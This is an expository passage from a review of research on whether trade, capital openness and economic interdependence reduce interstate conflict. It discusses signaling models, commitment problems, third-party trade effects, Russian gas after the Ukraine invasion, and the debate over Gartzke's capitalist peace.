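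In an extended version of the model, B can end the economic relationship before A makes an offer. If B is prepared to fight, it expects to lose the relationship anyway, so it gives up little by ending it early. If B would rather accept a poor settlement than fight, it keeps the relationship. A sees B's choice and makes a better offer if B has ended the relationship. B can therefore show its determination without a war.

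The signal works only if governments can interrupt the relationship, and it works best if the interruption hurts both sides. A government that damages only its own economy may prove it is serious, but it also weakens its position in the negotiations that follow.

Gartzke and colleagues thought that investment was especially suited to making threats believable. When a leader threatens another country, investors fear for their money and either withdraw it or demand higher returns. If the leader of an open economy keeps making threats while money is leaving, the opponent can see that the issue matters more to that leader than the cost. The leader of a closed economy can make the same threats without this cost, so the opponent has less reason to believe them.

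They illustrate the argument with two crises. In 1911, France sent troops to Fez in Morocco, and Germany demanded compensation. Negotiations broke down in July, and France and Britain began withdrawing funds from German banks. By September, Germany faced a financial crisis that threatened its currency and the gold standard, and in November it recognized Morocco as a French protectorate. In 1956, Britain and France attacked Egypt after it nationalized the Suez Canal. The United States opposed the attack and began selling pounds on November 5. It threatened to keep selling and to block Britain's access to reserves at the International Monetary Fund. Britain ordered a ceasefire the next day.

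In both cases, economic pressure worked without a war between the countries applying it and those that gave way. But Germany and Britain may have given way because they couldn't bear the losses, regardless of what they had learned about their opponents' determination. This is particularly likely in the Suez crisis, because selling pounds hurt Britain much more than it hurt the United States. The Suez case also began with a military attack that economic ties had failed to prevent, and Germany was at war with France and Britain three years after the Moroccan crisis.

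Gartzke and colleagues also tested their argument statistically on the Cold War data on neighbors and major powers that Oneal and Russett had used. They counted only the year in which a dispute began, which gave them 622 cases, compared with 947 dyad-years with a dispute in the earlier study. They added two measures of capital ties, using the lower of the two countries' scores for each. The first was the number of restrictions on foreign exchange and payments, out of eight types, that a government had not imposed, and the second was foreign direct investment divided by GDP. They also recorded whether two countries tied their currencies to the same foreign currency or, in a few cases, belonged to the European Monetary System. They controlled for trade, democracy, alliances, relative power, growth, contiguity and years since the last dispute.

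Their full model gives these risks for two neighbors without an alliance and with average values on the other measures:

| Change from the baseline pair | Annual risk of a new dispute |
|---|---|
| None | 1.05% |
| Shared currency arrangement | 0.54% |
| Both capital measures one standard deviation higher | 0.28% |
| Both capital measures and trade dependence one standard deviation higher, with a shared currency arrangement | 0.13% |

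Higher values on the two capital measures are associated with a 73 percent reduction in risk, far more than the 30 percent that Russett and colleagues had found for trade in the same period. But because data on foreign investment were scarce, the full model uses only 2,133 of the original 20,990 dyad-years, and the countries that reported such data may have differed from the rest in other ways. In this small sample, the standard error for a shared currency arrangement is larger than the estimate itself, so the 0.54 and 0.13 percent in the table are not reliable.

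The result for open capital markets is the most convincing. It holds in a model that leaves out investment flows, which keeps 9,303 dyad-years in the sample. In that model, fewer restrictions on capital were still associated with significantly fewer disputes, while trade dependence had almost no effect. Gartzke later made capital openness a central part of his theory of the capitalist peace.

None of this shows that signaling is the cause. Gartzke and colleagues could not observe signals, because the data record only each state's most hostile action in a dispute, and signals mostly occur before anyone threatens force. They inferred signaling from the lower number of disputes because the opportunity-cost argument, as they understood it, predicted no effect. After Polachek and Xiang corrected the proof, both explanations predicted fewer disputes, so the lower number no longer favored signaling.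 Polachek and Xiang add that the signal depends on opportunity costs, since a state would prove nothing by ending a worthless relationship.

Another finding fits the signaling argument better. Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo found that pairs of liberal states have fewer militarized conflicts than other pairs but more conflicts that involve no military action. We would expect this if such states use economic and diplomatic pressure in place of force. If they had less to quarrel about, or were more afraid of any breakdown in relations, both kinds of conflict should be rarer. A better test would follow individual crises to see whether governments made concessions after their opponents accepted an economic loss.

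### Pressure from exporters and banks

The models above treat each state as a single decision maker, but the people who would lose money in a war are usually not the ones who decide to start it. Firms that export to a rival and banks that lend to it have a reason to lobby for peace. Their influence depends on how much the government needs their support, as Ito's argument about voters in democracies implies.

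Etel Solingen argues that trade's peaceful effect can build up over time, according to a review by Gartzke and colleagues. Political coalitions that favor open economies cooperate with similar coalitions in neighboring countries. The resulting growth strengthens these coalitions at home, and whole regions can become more peaceful. In this account, trade changes what governments want as well as what they would lose by fighting.

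Lobbies can also make a war more likely. Paul Papayoanou points out that companies with business in a rival country may oppose a strong response to its expansion. A rival that wants to change the status quo and knows this can threaten to cut economic ties, making it harder for the government that wants to keep the peace to resist. By restraining its own government, the lobby might then encourage the rival, so whether business interests prevent war depends on which government they restrain.

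### When a rising power cannot bind itself

Commitment problems can cause a war even if both sides know everything about each other. Suppose the province in the earlier example is worth 100 now and another 200 in later years. A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today, but B is growing, so A's chance will later fall to 30 percent. Each side loses 10 by fighting, and the winner keeps the province permanently.

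A can expect 0.6 × 300 − 10 = 170 from a war today. If A keeps the peace, B can give it the whole province for now, which is worth 100. Later, though, A could get only 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 by fighting, so B would have no reason to offer more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 150 to A, so A attacks. Both sides would be better off if B promised A 80 in the later years and kept its promise. A would then get 180, and B would get 120 instead of the 110 it can expect from a war today. But nobody can make B keep that promise once it is strong.

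In this example, trade would prevent the war if it brought A more than 20 now. Trade in later years would help less. If B can make a final offer once it has grown strong, it can demand more of the province in return for continued trade, which would still leave A with 50.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, studied a similar problem in the laboratory. In each of two rounds, a rising side made an offer, and a declining side accepted it or fought. The declining side's chance of winning fell between the rounds. Participants fought fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller, when the rising side could commit itself, and when they could communicate or play repeatedly. These results support the logic of the commitment problem, although laboratory participants don't face the pressures that governments do.

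*Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) shows that commitment problems can also arise between countries whose power is not changing. In its model, two countries dispute a resource over two periods. They decide how much to spend on arms and then either fight or negotiate a division based on their military strength. If they negotiate, they can trade, but they cannot agree in advance on how to divide the resource in the next period, so they may have to arm again. If they fight, they lose their trade and destroy some of the resource, but war can still be tempting because the winner gains an advantage in later disputes and can spend less on arms.

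In a simplified example, two equal countries share 100 units of a resource in each period, and each spends 10 on arms. If they divide the remaining 80 peacefully, each gets 40 a period, or 80 over two periods. Suppose a war would permanently destroy a tenth of the resource and free the winner from any need to arm. Each country would have an even chance of winning 72 now and 90 later, which is worth 81, so without trade war is slightly better than peace. If trade is worth 3 to each country in each period, peace is worth 86 and is the better choice. If each country needed to spend only 5 on arms, peace would be worth 90 even without trade, compared with 85.5 for war.

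In the full model, countries choose how much to arm, and a country may arm more heavily because it plans to attack. Garfinkel and Syropoulos call peace stable if both countries prefer it to war and neither would gain by breaking it. Their results depend on how destructive war is and how much the countries gain from trade:

- **Very destructive war.** Peace is stable even if the countries gain almost nothing from trade. Large gains for both countries can still make a difference, because they allow the two to live in peace without arming at all.
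- **Moderately destructive war, very different goods.** The gains from trade are large, because neither country can easily make do without the other's goods. Trade alone can then make peace stable, however the resource is divided between them.
- **Moderately destructive war, similar goods.** The gains from trade are small, and the countries arm even in peacetime. Peace is stable only if one country has much more of the resource than the other.

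Peace is less secure between equal countries, even though they gain the most from trade. They also arm most heavily against each other, so the winner of a war would save the most on future arms. In an unequal pair, the smaller country has too few resources to expect much from a war, and the larger one spends less on arms and has less to gain by eliminating its rival.

Peace is also more stable in this model when governments care less about the future. This reverses the common argument that patient partners cooperate because they value the relationship. Here, a patient government gives more weight to the years of savings that would follow a victory. This is a theoretical result from a working paper, and it does not show how often real governments reason this way.

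*Interstate Conflict and International Trade* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) reviews several ways trade could also affect how much countries arm. If two rivals buy each other's goods, each has a reason to arm less, because taking land from the other would reduce the other's production and make its exports more expensive. But trade may give both more reason to arm if it raises the value of the land they are fighting over, for example because both export crops grown on it. Trade also makes countries richer, and a smaller country, which gains more from trade, may spend enough of that gain on weapons to threaten its neighbor.

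Their work with Yoto Yotov suggests that trade's effect on military spending depends on the trading partner. Countries spend less on their armed forces when trade with their rivals is cheaper, and more when trade with their friends is cheaper. The first result supports the liberal view, but the second means that a general increase in world trade could leave two rivals either more or less heavily armed.

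## Does it matter who needs whom, and whether a partner can be replaced?

A government that fights a trading partner may be able to replace some of the lost trade by dealing with other countries or producing more at home. The better this outside option is, the less the government loses by going to war. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig concluded that trade with an opponent therefore reduces the risk of conflict, while trade with everyone else increases it. Other researchers found that trade with other countries also encourages peace. Much of the disagreement is about whether third countries would keep trading with a state at war.

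### Trade with an opponent and trade with everyone else

In *Make Trade not War?* (2007), Martin, Mayer and Thoenig wanted to explain why conflict had not declined in step with the growth of world trade. Trade grew in the late nineteenth century, but military conflicts remained frequent. Both collapsed between the world wars. Trade then grew sharply in the 1990s without a clear fall in conflict.

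In Martin and colleagues' model, a dispute has already begun, and two governments negotiate over it, each knowing something about its prospects in a war that the other doesn't. The less the two countries stand to lose from a war, the more likely the dispute is to escalate. The governments use the best negotiating procedure available that lets either of them leave the talks at any time. Unlike Polachek and Xiang's result, this one therefore doesn't depend on one side making a single offer.

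They then add trade. People in each country want a variety of goods, some made at home, some by the opponent and some elsewhere. A war reduces what both countries produce and makes it more expensive for them to trade with each other. For two countries of equal size, the result is approximately:

probability of escalation = 1 − C² / V²

C = σλ / (σ − 1) + τ₁ × B − (λ / (σ − 1) − τ₂) × M

C is the cost of war, and V is how uncertain the governments are about each other's prospects. B is imports from the opponent as a share of income, and M is imports from everyone else. The war destroys a share λ of each country's productive capacity and raises trade costs by τ₁ with the opponent and by τ₂ with others. σ is how easily buyers can switch between goods.

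Suppose that a war would destroy 10 percent of capacity, raise trade costs with the opponent by 40 percent and leave other trade costs unchanged. With σ at 6 and V at 0.2, the formula gives:

| Imports from the opponent | Imports from everyone else | Risk that a dispute escalates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of income | 25% of income | 54% |
| 10% | 25% | 40% |
| 5% | 50% | 58% |

A country loses more from a war if it imports more from its opponent. Importing more from other countries reduces the loss, because people who consume mostly those countries' goods lose less when war damages production at home and in the opponent's country.

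If trade costs fall everywhere, both effects operate at once. In a world of identical countries, the harmful effect outweighs the other if there are enough countries (more than 22, with the numbers above). But if the whole world is divided into two coalitions, neither has anyone else to trade with, and more trade can only make war between them less likely. Martin and colleagues therefore expect globalization to increase the risk of local wars and reduce the risk of world wars.

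The argument assumes that one country's goods can at least partly replace another's. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the result may change if goods are complements, meaning that they are needed together. A car factory that gets its chips from one country and its engines from another can't make up for missing chips with extra engines. Trade with the engine supplier might then make war with the chip supplier more costly, because the engines would be useless without the chips.

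### How large are the two effects?

Martin and colleagues tested the model with data for 1950 to 2000. They counted displays of force, uses of force and wars. They left out boat seizures, and this removed many of the fishing incidents that make dispute data hard to interpret.

They first checked what conflict does to trade. After a conflict, trade between the two countries was over 35 percent lower than their size, distance and other characteristics would predict, and it took about 17 years to return to normal. Russett and Oneal had estimated a loss of only 8 percent. The same countries' imports from the rest of the world fell by only about 5 percent, and their exports to it showed no clear change. This fits the model's assumption that a conflict mostly damages trade between the opponents.

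The main analysis covers 219,947 dyad-years and 1,150 conflicts. It uses trade from four years earlier and controls for distance, democracy, alliances, similarity of votes at the United Nations and twenty years of past conflict. Martin and colleagues then calculated what the risk would have been in 2000 if trade had stayed at its 1970 level. For countries less than 1,000 kilometers apart, they found:

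| Trade in 2000 | Average annual risk of conflict |
|---|---|
| At its actual level | 3.31% |
| With each other at the 1970 level | 4.63% |
| With everyone else at the 1970 level | 1.93% |
| Both at the 1970 level | 2.74% |

By this estimate, three decades of growing trade raised the risk of conflict between nearby countries from 2.74 to 3.31 percent, an increase of about a fifth. Among a hundred such pairs, that would be about one more conflict every two years. The change was extremely small for countries more than 2,000 kilometers apart, which have less to quarrel about.

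The two opposite effects are better supported than the 20 percent increase, which is the small difference between two large numbers. Martin and colleagues also ran a simpler regression on nearby pairs alone, with coefficients of −0.125 for trade with each other and 0.210 for trade with everyone else. Between 1970 and 2000, the median nearby pair's trade with each other grew by 164 percent, and their trade with everyone else grew by 65 percent. Applying the coefficients to that growth gives an 11 percent fall in risk and an 11 percent rise, which cancel out. This regression leaves out important controls, so it isn't the better estimate, but it shows how easily the net effect can disappear.

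Each effect is also in doubt on its own. When Martin and colleagues compared each pair only with itself over time, the harmful effect of outside trade remained, but the benefit of trade with the opponent did not. They attribute this to poor trade data for countries in conflict. The benefit returned when they used the tariff and remoteness instruments, but these later failed when Ito tried them. When Martin and colleagues counted only wars, trade with the opponent still reduced the risk, but the estimate for outside trade was no longer statistically significant.

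### Can trade with third countries encourage peace?

Jong-Wha Lee and Ju Hyun Pyun reached the opposite conclusion about outside trade in *Does Trade Integration Contribute to Peace?* (2016). They analyzed 243,225 observations of pairs of countries over the same period, 1950 to 2000, and found that two countries' trade with each other and their openness to trade with the whole world both reduced the risk of conflict between them.

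Pyun and Lee (2009), in *Globalisation promotes peace*, reported the size of these effects from an earlier version of the study with 290,040 observations. Raising trade between two countries by 10 percent from the world average lowered their risk of conflict by about 0.1 percent, or 1.9 percent if they were neighbors. Raising their openness by 10 percent lowered the risk by about 2.6 percent, even when trade with each other stayed the same. These are proportional changes, so the extra openness would reduce a 0.5 percent annual risk only to about 0.49 percent.

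Pyun and Lee suggest that companies and governments elsewhere prefer to deal with peaceful countries, so a state that starts a war may lose trade with many partners besides its opponent. They also think that openness encourages democracy and respect for international law, and gives more influence to officials who care about the economy. Any such change in how a country is governed could reduce conflict even if every third country were willing to trade with an aggressor.

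The two teams covered the same years and both held trade between the opponents constant, so the contradiction probably comes from their samples, measures or controls. Their results agree on distance. Martin and colleagues found that outside trade increased the risk of conflict most between countries close to each other. According to their summary for the Cato Institute, Lee and Pyun found that openness reduced the risk most between distant countries, while bilateral trade reduced it most between neighbors. Outside trade may therefore reduce what countries lose by fighting mainly when they already have a border or a minority to fight over, while distant countries, with fewer such quarrels, are more influenced by the benefits of staying on good terms with the world. This would explain part of the difference, but not why the average effects have opposite signs.

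The model suggests another explanation. In the earlier example, trade with third countries reduces the economic loss from war only if the war raises the costs of that trade by less than 2 percent. If it raises them by more, each additional import from a third country increases the loss. Lee and Pyun's explanation about peaceful partners in effect depends on war raising these costs by a lot.

The number of outside partners could matter as well as the amount of trade. *Trade Concentration and Interstate Conflict* (Kleinberg, Robinson and French, 2012) associates concentrated outside trade with less conflict. Suppose two countries each import goods worth 30 percent of GDP from third countries, one from thirty suppliers and the other from two. They score the same on Martin and colleagues' measure, but the first can replace several lost suppliers, while the second has to worry about what two governments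 will think of its war, since either could do it serious harm.

Yakovlev and Spleen (2022) addressed the contradiction by replacing total outside trade with an index of how widely a country spreads its trade. They found that the effect of diversification on disputes depended on other conditions, so perhaps neither side's claim holds everywhere.

### Do third countries keep trading with a state at war?

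In *War and Third-party Trade*, Feldman and Sadeh (2018) examined how war affects trade with countries that are not fighting. Their data cover 191 countries and territories from 1885 to 2000, with 857,435 observations of one country's exports to another. They allowed for each pair's usual level of trade and for anything that affected a country's total exports or imports in a given year.

Countries at war with each other traded 64 percent less than otherwise expected. Their trade with third countries was 23 percent lower on average, but the size of the drop varied widely. Feldman and Sadeh measured how similar two countries' interests were by comparing their alliances, on a scale from −1 (completely opposed) to 1 (identical). A third country at the hostile end of the scale traded about 30 percent less with a combatant than one in the middle did. Countries whose interests matched those of a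 combatant's enemy also traded 25 to 36 percent less with that combatant, depending on which alliances were counted. Friendly countries traded more than neutral ones, but most of the wartime change came from hostile countries cutting trade rather than from friends increasing it.

After accounting for these political differences, Feldman and Sadeh concluded that war on average hardly affected other trade with third countries. Wars damage combatants' economies and lead to blockades, but combatants also look for new buyers and suppliers. In 1914, for example, Britain's exports and re-exports to Sweden, Norway and the Netherlands tripled.

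Their conclusion about replacement is less certain than their conclusion about hostile countries. The remaining estimates still imply 14 to 19 percent less trade with third countries, but they are too imprecise to rule out no effect. For 1950 to 2000, the estimated losses are larger, at 21 to 27 percent, and the evidence is stronger. Feldman and Sadeh think trade has been harder to replace since 1950 because more of it consists of parts for international supply chains. Martin and colleagues left this complementarity out of their model.

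These figures also help explain why Martin and colleagues found so little damage to outside trade in the same decades. Feldman and Sadeh studied wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, while most of the conflicts Martin and colleagues studied were much smaller. Third countries may keep trading with a country after a border clash but pull back when it fights a major war. If so, outside trade would reduce the economic losses from a small conflict, but the risk of losing that trade could still discourage a major war, especially for a country that trades heavily with its opponent's friends.

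### When only one side depends on the trade

A small country may have few alternatives to a large trading partner that hardly needs it. Albert Hirschman explained how the larger country can use this in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Even if two countries' exports to each other are equal in value, one may find it much harder to do without them. The other country gains influence because it can stop the trade.

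According to Hirschman, this influence depends on how much the other country gains from the trade, how painful it would be to adjust to losing it, and how strong the groups are that live off it. A government that wants influence should therefore buy goods that its partner can't easily sell elsewhere, and encourage the partner to build its economy around them.

Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with southeastern Europe. In 1938, Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, but Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's. Bulgaria joined Germany's alliance in March 1941. Yugoslavia, which also traded heavily with Germany, joined the same month. Two days later there was a coup in Belgrade, and Germany then invaded. These countries' dependence on Germany may have helped it get its way without fighting, but it didn't stop Germany from using force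 when one of them became unreliable.

One-sided dependence thus has uncertain effects on peace. The dependent side will accept a worse settlement, as in the earlier example of the disputed province, which gives the stronger side less reason to fight. But the dispute may still end in war if the stronger side demands too much or the dependent side fears that its dependence will become permanent.

The statistics on unequal pairs don't settle the question, partly because the usual measures presuppose an answer. The weak-link measure gives the same score to a pair in which trade is worth 0.5 percent of each country's GDP and a pair in which it is worth 0.5 percent of one country's GDP and 10 percent of the other's. Averaging the two countries' scores, as Martin and colleagues do with imports, scores the second pair about ten times as high as the first, so neither measure alone can show whether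 inequality is dangerous.

Barbieri's symmetry measure addresses inequality more directly, but her results conflict with Russett and Oneal's. Håvard Hegre's *Size Asymmetry, Trade, and Militarized Conflict* (2004) separated the amount of trade from the difference in the countries' size, and found that trade reduced conflict most clearly between countries of similar size. The safest reading is that trade does less to keep the peace between unequal partners. There is little good evidence that it makes conflict between them more likely.

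### Russian gas and the invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 while it was the European Union's largest gas supplier. The International Energy Agency calculated that Russia had provided about 45 percent of the EU's gas imports in 2021 and close to 40 percent of the gas the EU used. Russia depended on this trade too. Oil and gas provided about 45 percent of its federal budget in 2021, and most of its gas export pipelines led to Europe.

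However, Russia attacked Ukraine, not the EU. Trade between Russia and Ukraine had fallen sharply after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and Ukraine had stopped buying gas directly from Russia in 2015. The invasion therefore mainly tests whether trade with third countries restrains a government, as Lee and Pyun suggest, rather than whether trade between two countries keeps them from fighting each other.

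Moscow had reasons to expect a limited European response. After 2014, the EU imposed sanctions but did not target gas, and in 2015 European companies agreed to help build Nord Stream 2, another pipeline from Russia to Germany. Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, also cut its exports to Europe by about a quarter in the last months of 2021, although prices were high. Europe therefore had unusually little gas in storage and more to fear from a dispute with Russia. Nobody outside the Russian leadership knows exactly what it expected, but it apparently did not foresee how far the response would go. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said in March 2022 that nobody predicting sanctions could have thought of this.

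The EU kept buying Russian gas after the invasion began, and Russia made most of the early cuts. It stopped deliveries to Poland and Bulgaria in April, reduced the flow through the first Nord Stream pipeline in June and July, and halted it at the end of August. This looks like an attempt at the kind of influence Hirschman described. The benchmark European gas price, which had usually been around €20 per megawatt-hour before 2021, briefly passed €300, but European governments continued to arm Ukraine.

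Europe replaced the gas faster than many expected. It imported over 60 percent more liquefied natural gas in 2022, much of it from the United States, and the EU cut its gas consumption by about 13 percent. Germany opened its first floating import terminal that December, ten months after the invasion. By 2023, Russia's share of EU gas imports had fallen to about 15 percent. Europe paid heavily for this, and also benefited from a mild winter and weak Chinese demand for gas.

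Russia quickly found other buyers for its oil, especially India and China, because tankers can change course. It could not redirect its pipeline gas in the same way. The EU had bought about 155 billion cubic meters of gas from Russia in 2021. The only large pipeline to China carried about 15 billion in 2022 and 23 billion in 2023, and it drew on different gas fields from those that had supplied Europe. High prices protected Russian revenue at first, but Gazprom reported a loss for 2023, its first annual loss in more than two decades.

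The pattern is close to what Feldman and Sadeh found in earlier wars. Countries friendly to Ukraine cut their trade with Russia, and other countries bought much of what they had stopped buying. Outside options also change with time. In early 2022, Europe seemed the more vulnerable side, because homes and factories needed gas every day. Within two years, it had replaced most of its Russian gas, while Gazprom still had no comparable market for its western gas.

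The invasion disproves the claim that heavy trade makes a major war impossible, although few liberals have made that claim. It doesn't show whether trade with Europe made an invasion less likely, because trade could have lowered the risk without eliminating it. It also doesn't show why trade failed to deter Russia. Its leaders may have cared more about Ukraine than about any plausible loss, expected a quick victory and a weak response, or believed that Europe needed them more than they needed Europe. In the last two cases, a more accurate estimate of what they stood to lose might have stopped them.

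## Is it trade or capitalism that keeps the peace?

Countries that trade a lot also tend to be rich and to let money move freely across their borders, so the peace that Oneal and Russett attributed to trade may come from wealth or finance. In *The Capitalist Peace*, Gartzke (2007) argued that it mostly does. When he added a measure of financial openness to Oneal and Russett's model, the estimated effect of trade fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. But he had no data on financial openness for some communist countries or for the years before 1966, so the drop may partly reflect a change in which countries and years he compared.

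### Gartzke's three causes of peace

The capitalist peace is the claim that development, open capital markets and shared interests, rather than democracy or trade alone, explain peace among rich states.

Development makes a neighbor's land less worth taking. In a farming economy, land produces most of the wealth, and a conqueror can keep the farms running. In a rich economy, wealth depends more on skills, companies and credit, which are hard to seize, as Angell argued. Soldiers also cost more where wages are high, so a rich country can usually buy oil or grain more cheaply than it can conquer the places that produce them.

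But development also gives a country the ships, aircraft and bases to fight far from home. Gartzke therefore expected development to reduce conflict between neighbors but increase it between distant states. Britain's war with Argentina in 1982 partly fits this, because few countries could have sent a fleet 13,000 kilometers to the Falkland Islands. The war also shows that a rich country will sometimes fight over land with little economic value.

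Rich countries can still disagree about other governments' policies and alliances, so Gartzke's second cause of peace is similar interests. Two governments that want the same international order have less to fight over. This applies only to goals that both can achieve together, since wanting the same province gives two governments a reason to fight.

Open capital markets are the third cause of peace, because they make a leader's threats more believable, as in the signaling model Gartzke developed with Li and Boehmer.

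Trade in goods plays only a small part in this theory. Two countries could trade little with each other and still be at peace because they are rich, want similar things and have open capital markets.

### What happened to the effect of trade

Gartzke tested the theory on all pairs of countries between 1950 and 1992. He started with Oneal and Russett's specification, including their weak-link measure of trade, and then added his variables. His measure of financial openness came from his study with Li and Boehmer and covers eight types of restriction on foreign exchange and payments.

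In the baseline model, the coefficient on trade was −37.8, with a standard error of 15.9. After he added financial openness, it was −16.9, with a standard error of 10.1. Trade dependence is a fraction of GDP in these models, so a rise from nothing to 1 percent of GDP multiplies the odds of a dispute by e to the power of −0.378 in the first model and −0.169 in the second:

| Model | Change in odds when trade rises from 0 to 1% of GDP | 95 percent confidence interval |
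|---|---|---|
| Without financial openness | −31% | −50% to −6% |
| With financial openness | −16% | −31% to +3% |

The second estimate is compatible with no effect, but also with the 31 percent reduction in the first model. Gartzke's result therefore weakens the evidence that trade keeps the peace, but does not show that trade has no effect.

The coefficient on financial openness was −0.188, so each restriction that the less open country removes lowers the odds of a dispute by about 17 percent. In the same model, additional trade worth 1 percent of GDP lowers the odds by almost as much, but that estimate is too imprecise to be reliable.

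Gartzke reported much larger differences for his own variables. Disputes were about five times as likely between the least financially open pairs of countries as between the most open, and about five times as likely between pairs with the most dissimilar interests as between those with the most similar. The risk was about 2.5 times as high at the lowest level of development as at the highest.

These comparisons are between opposite extremes, and few real pairs of countries differ that much. The coefficient implies that if a government removed two of the eight restrictions, the odds of a dispute would fall by about 31 percent, the same as the baseline estimate for trade worth 1 percent of GDP.

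Financial openness is also hard to separate from trade. Importers need foreign currency to pay for goods, so a government that rations it restricts trade as well as investment. If removing those restrictions increases trade, and trade then reduces conflict, some of the benefit that the model attributes to open finance comes through trade. Trade may also lead to financial openness, because companies that trade abroad may persuade their governments to relax financial controls. In that case, holding financial openness constant leaves out part of trade's contribution to peace.

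Reverse causation is as much of a problem for finance as for trade. Britain introduced exchange controls when it entered the Second World War in 1939 and kept them until 1979. If governments impose such controls when they expect a war, open capital markets will be correlated with peace even if they do nothing to preserve it. Nobody has found an event that opened capital markets as independently of politics as the development of jet aircraft increased trade.

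### The missing communist countries

Gartzke's baseline model uses 282,287 dyad-years, but the model with financial openness uses 166,140. The other 41 percent lack data on at least one variable, usually financial openness. His openness figures came from the International Monetary Fund, which the Soviet Union and several of its allies did not belong to for most of the Cold War.

These gaps could change the estimate for trade by themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little and had many disputes, so pairs like this one are part of the reason that trade and peace go together in the baseline model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 pairs with heavy trade and 1,000 with light trade:

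| | Pairs | Disputes in a year | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy trade | 1,000 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Light trade, all pairs | 1,000 | 6 | 0.6% |
| Light trade, without 200 pairs that have no financial data | 800 | 3 | 0.375% |

Heavy traders have half the risk of light traders in the full sample, but only 20 percent less risk in the reduced one. The apparent benefit of trade shrinks even before anyone controls for financial openness.

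Gartzke checked whether the smaller sample caused his results and concluded that it did not. For trade, the most informative check is to re-estimate the baseline model using only the 166,140 observations in that sample. If the trade coefficient is still near −38, adding financial openness explains the decline. If it is already near −17, the missing countries and years explain it.

Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, disagreed with Gartzke about the effect of the missing data, concluding that Gartzke's findings depended on leaving out certain communist countries and the years before 1966. Dafoe was defending the effect of democracy, which Gartzke also claimed to have explained away, so his article does not show that trade would regain its effect in a complete sample. But the two trade coefficients come from the same incomplete data, so they do not provide a clean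 comparison either.

### Do votes at the United Nations show what governments want?

Gartzke measured shared interests by how similarly two countries voted in the United Nations General Assembly. Voting records are available for most countries in most years and cover many issues. Governments' positions are easy to compare because they vote on the same resolutions.

However, most General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so a government can vote for something it does not much care about. It may also vote with a country that gives it aid. The resolutions often do not address the issues most likely to cause a war between two states. Iran and Iraq both opposed Israel at the United Nations in the 1980s while they fought each other for eight years. An index of their votes would count their agreement about Israel but not their quarrel over the Shatt al-Arab waterway.

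Conflict may also affect how governments vote. Governments that have become enemies may start to oppose each other's resolutions, and their votes will then predict a dispute that has other causes. In that case, the fivefold difference between similar and dissimilar pairs partly reflects existing hostility.

In an earlier exchange with Gartzke, Oneal and Russett also objected that a country's voting depends on its type of government, so controlling for votes may hide part of the effect of democracy. Gartzke (2000), in *Preferences and the Democratic Peace*, replied that governments' behavior depends on what they want as well as what they can do, and that studies that omit their preferences give biased results.

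Both arguments are reasonable. Suppose two countries become democracies, their governments start to vote alike, and they stop threatening each other. Their shared interests may have kept the peace, but democracy may have given them those interests. Trade could do the same if merchants and investors persuade both governments to support an open world economy. A regression that includes both votes and trade leaves out any effect trade has on peace by changing how governments vote.

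### Does capitalism explain the democratic peace?

Gartzke made the same argument about democracy as about trade. Democracies are often rich and financially open, so he claimed that capitalism rather than democracy explained the peace between them. More researchers have tested this claim than his claim about trade, and they have shown how much his results depend on the design of the model.

Besides the missing data, Dafoe found a problem with Gartzke's controls for regions of the world. These remove influences that all the countries in a region share, but they also discard much of the evidence on democracy. For example, Western Europe had many democracies and little conflict during the Cold War, but a model with regional controls leaves out the contrast with regions that had few democracies and more conflict. Dafoe also found mistakes in how Gartzke adjusted for time, which matter because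 two countries' risk of a dispute depends heavily on how long they have been at peace. He concluded that the democratic peace was still one of the most robust statistical relationships in international relations.

Seung-Whan Choi (2011) also reanalyzed Gartzke's data and rejected the conclusion that capitalism explains the democratic peace. This second independent reanalysis adds some evidence, but both used Gartzke's data on the same countries and years, so they mainly show that his result is sensitive to his modeling choices.

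Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, asked how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to explain the whole relationship between democracy and peace. Their method comes from the 1950s debate over smoking, when some scientists suggested that a hidden trait might make people both smoke and develop lung cancer. Smokers were about nine times as likely as nonsmokers to get the disease. Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues showed that a hidden trait could explain this whole difference only if it was at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers.

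Imai and Lo calculated that for some other factor to explain the democratic peace, it would have to be forty-seven times more prevalent in pairs of democracies than in other pairs. The factors researchers had already proposed were far too weak. By this standard, the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer.

This figure is for wars, which are so rare that a few more between democracies would reduce it considerably. Disputes of all kinds are only about two and a half times as common among other pairs of countries as among pairs of democracies, so a much weaker hidden cause could explain that difference. The method also does not rule out reverse causation, since countries that face no serious threat from their neighbors may find it easier to become and remain democracies.

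Even if Imai and Lo are right about democracy, financial openness could also reduce conflict. They tested whether factors such as wealth and openness could account for the whole democratic peace, not whether these factors have effects of their own. The same distinction applies to a later exchange. In 2014, Gartzke and Alex Weisiger argued that development and the differences between countries explained international conflict better than democracy did. *Built to last* (2016) found unstable results and errors in their tests. In its corrected analysis, a materially strong community of democracies was associated with fewer new conflicts.

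The evidence for development is better in poorer countries. Ekmekci (2014), in *Democratic vs. Capitalist Peace*, noted that neither side had tested its theory separately in the developing world. In every model he ran there, pairs of countries had significantly fewer conflicts when the poorer one was more developed, while democracy had no significant effect. But development alone does not seem to explain the apparent benefit of trade, because *How the Wealth of Nations Conditions the Liberal Peace* found that trade reduced fatal disputes independently of wealth. Financial openness is therefore the more serious rival to trade as an explanation for peace.

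### Do leaders learn from the markets?

If open capital markets prevent conflict by making threats more informative, we would expect officials in real crises to have noticed when an opponent's threats frightened investors and to have concluded that the threats were serious.

Dafoe and Kelsey (2014), in *Observing the capitalist peace*, looked for evidence of signaling through markets in six crises. They used a formal procedure to choose cases in which signaling was especially likely to occur and to leave evidence. They examined media reports, government documents and other sources to see whether the relevant people had drawn the right conclusions from how markets behaved.

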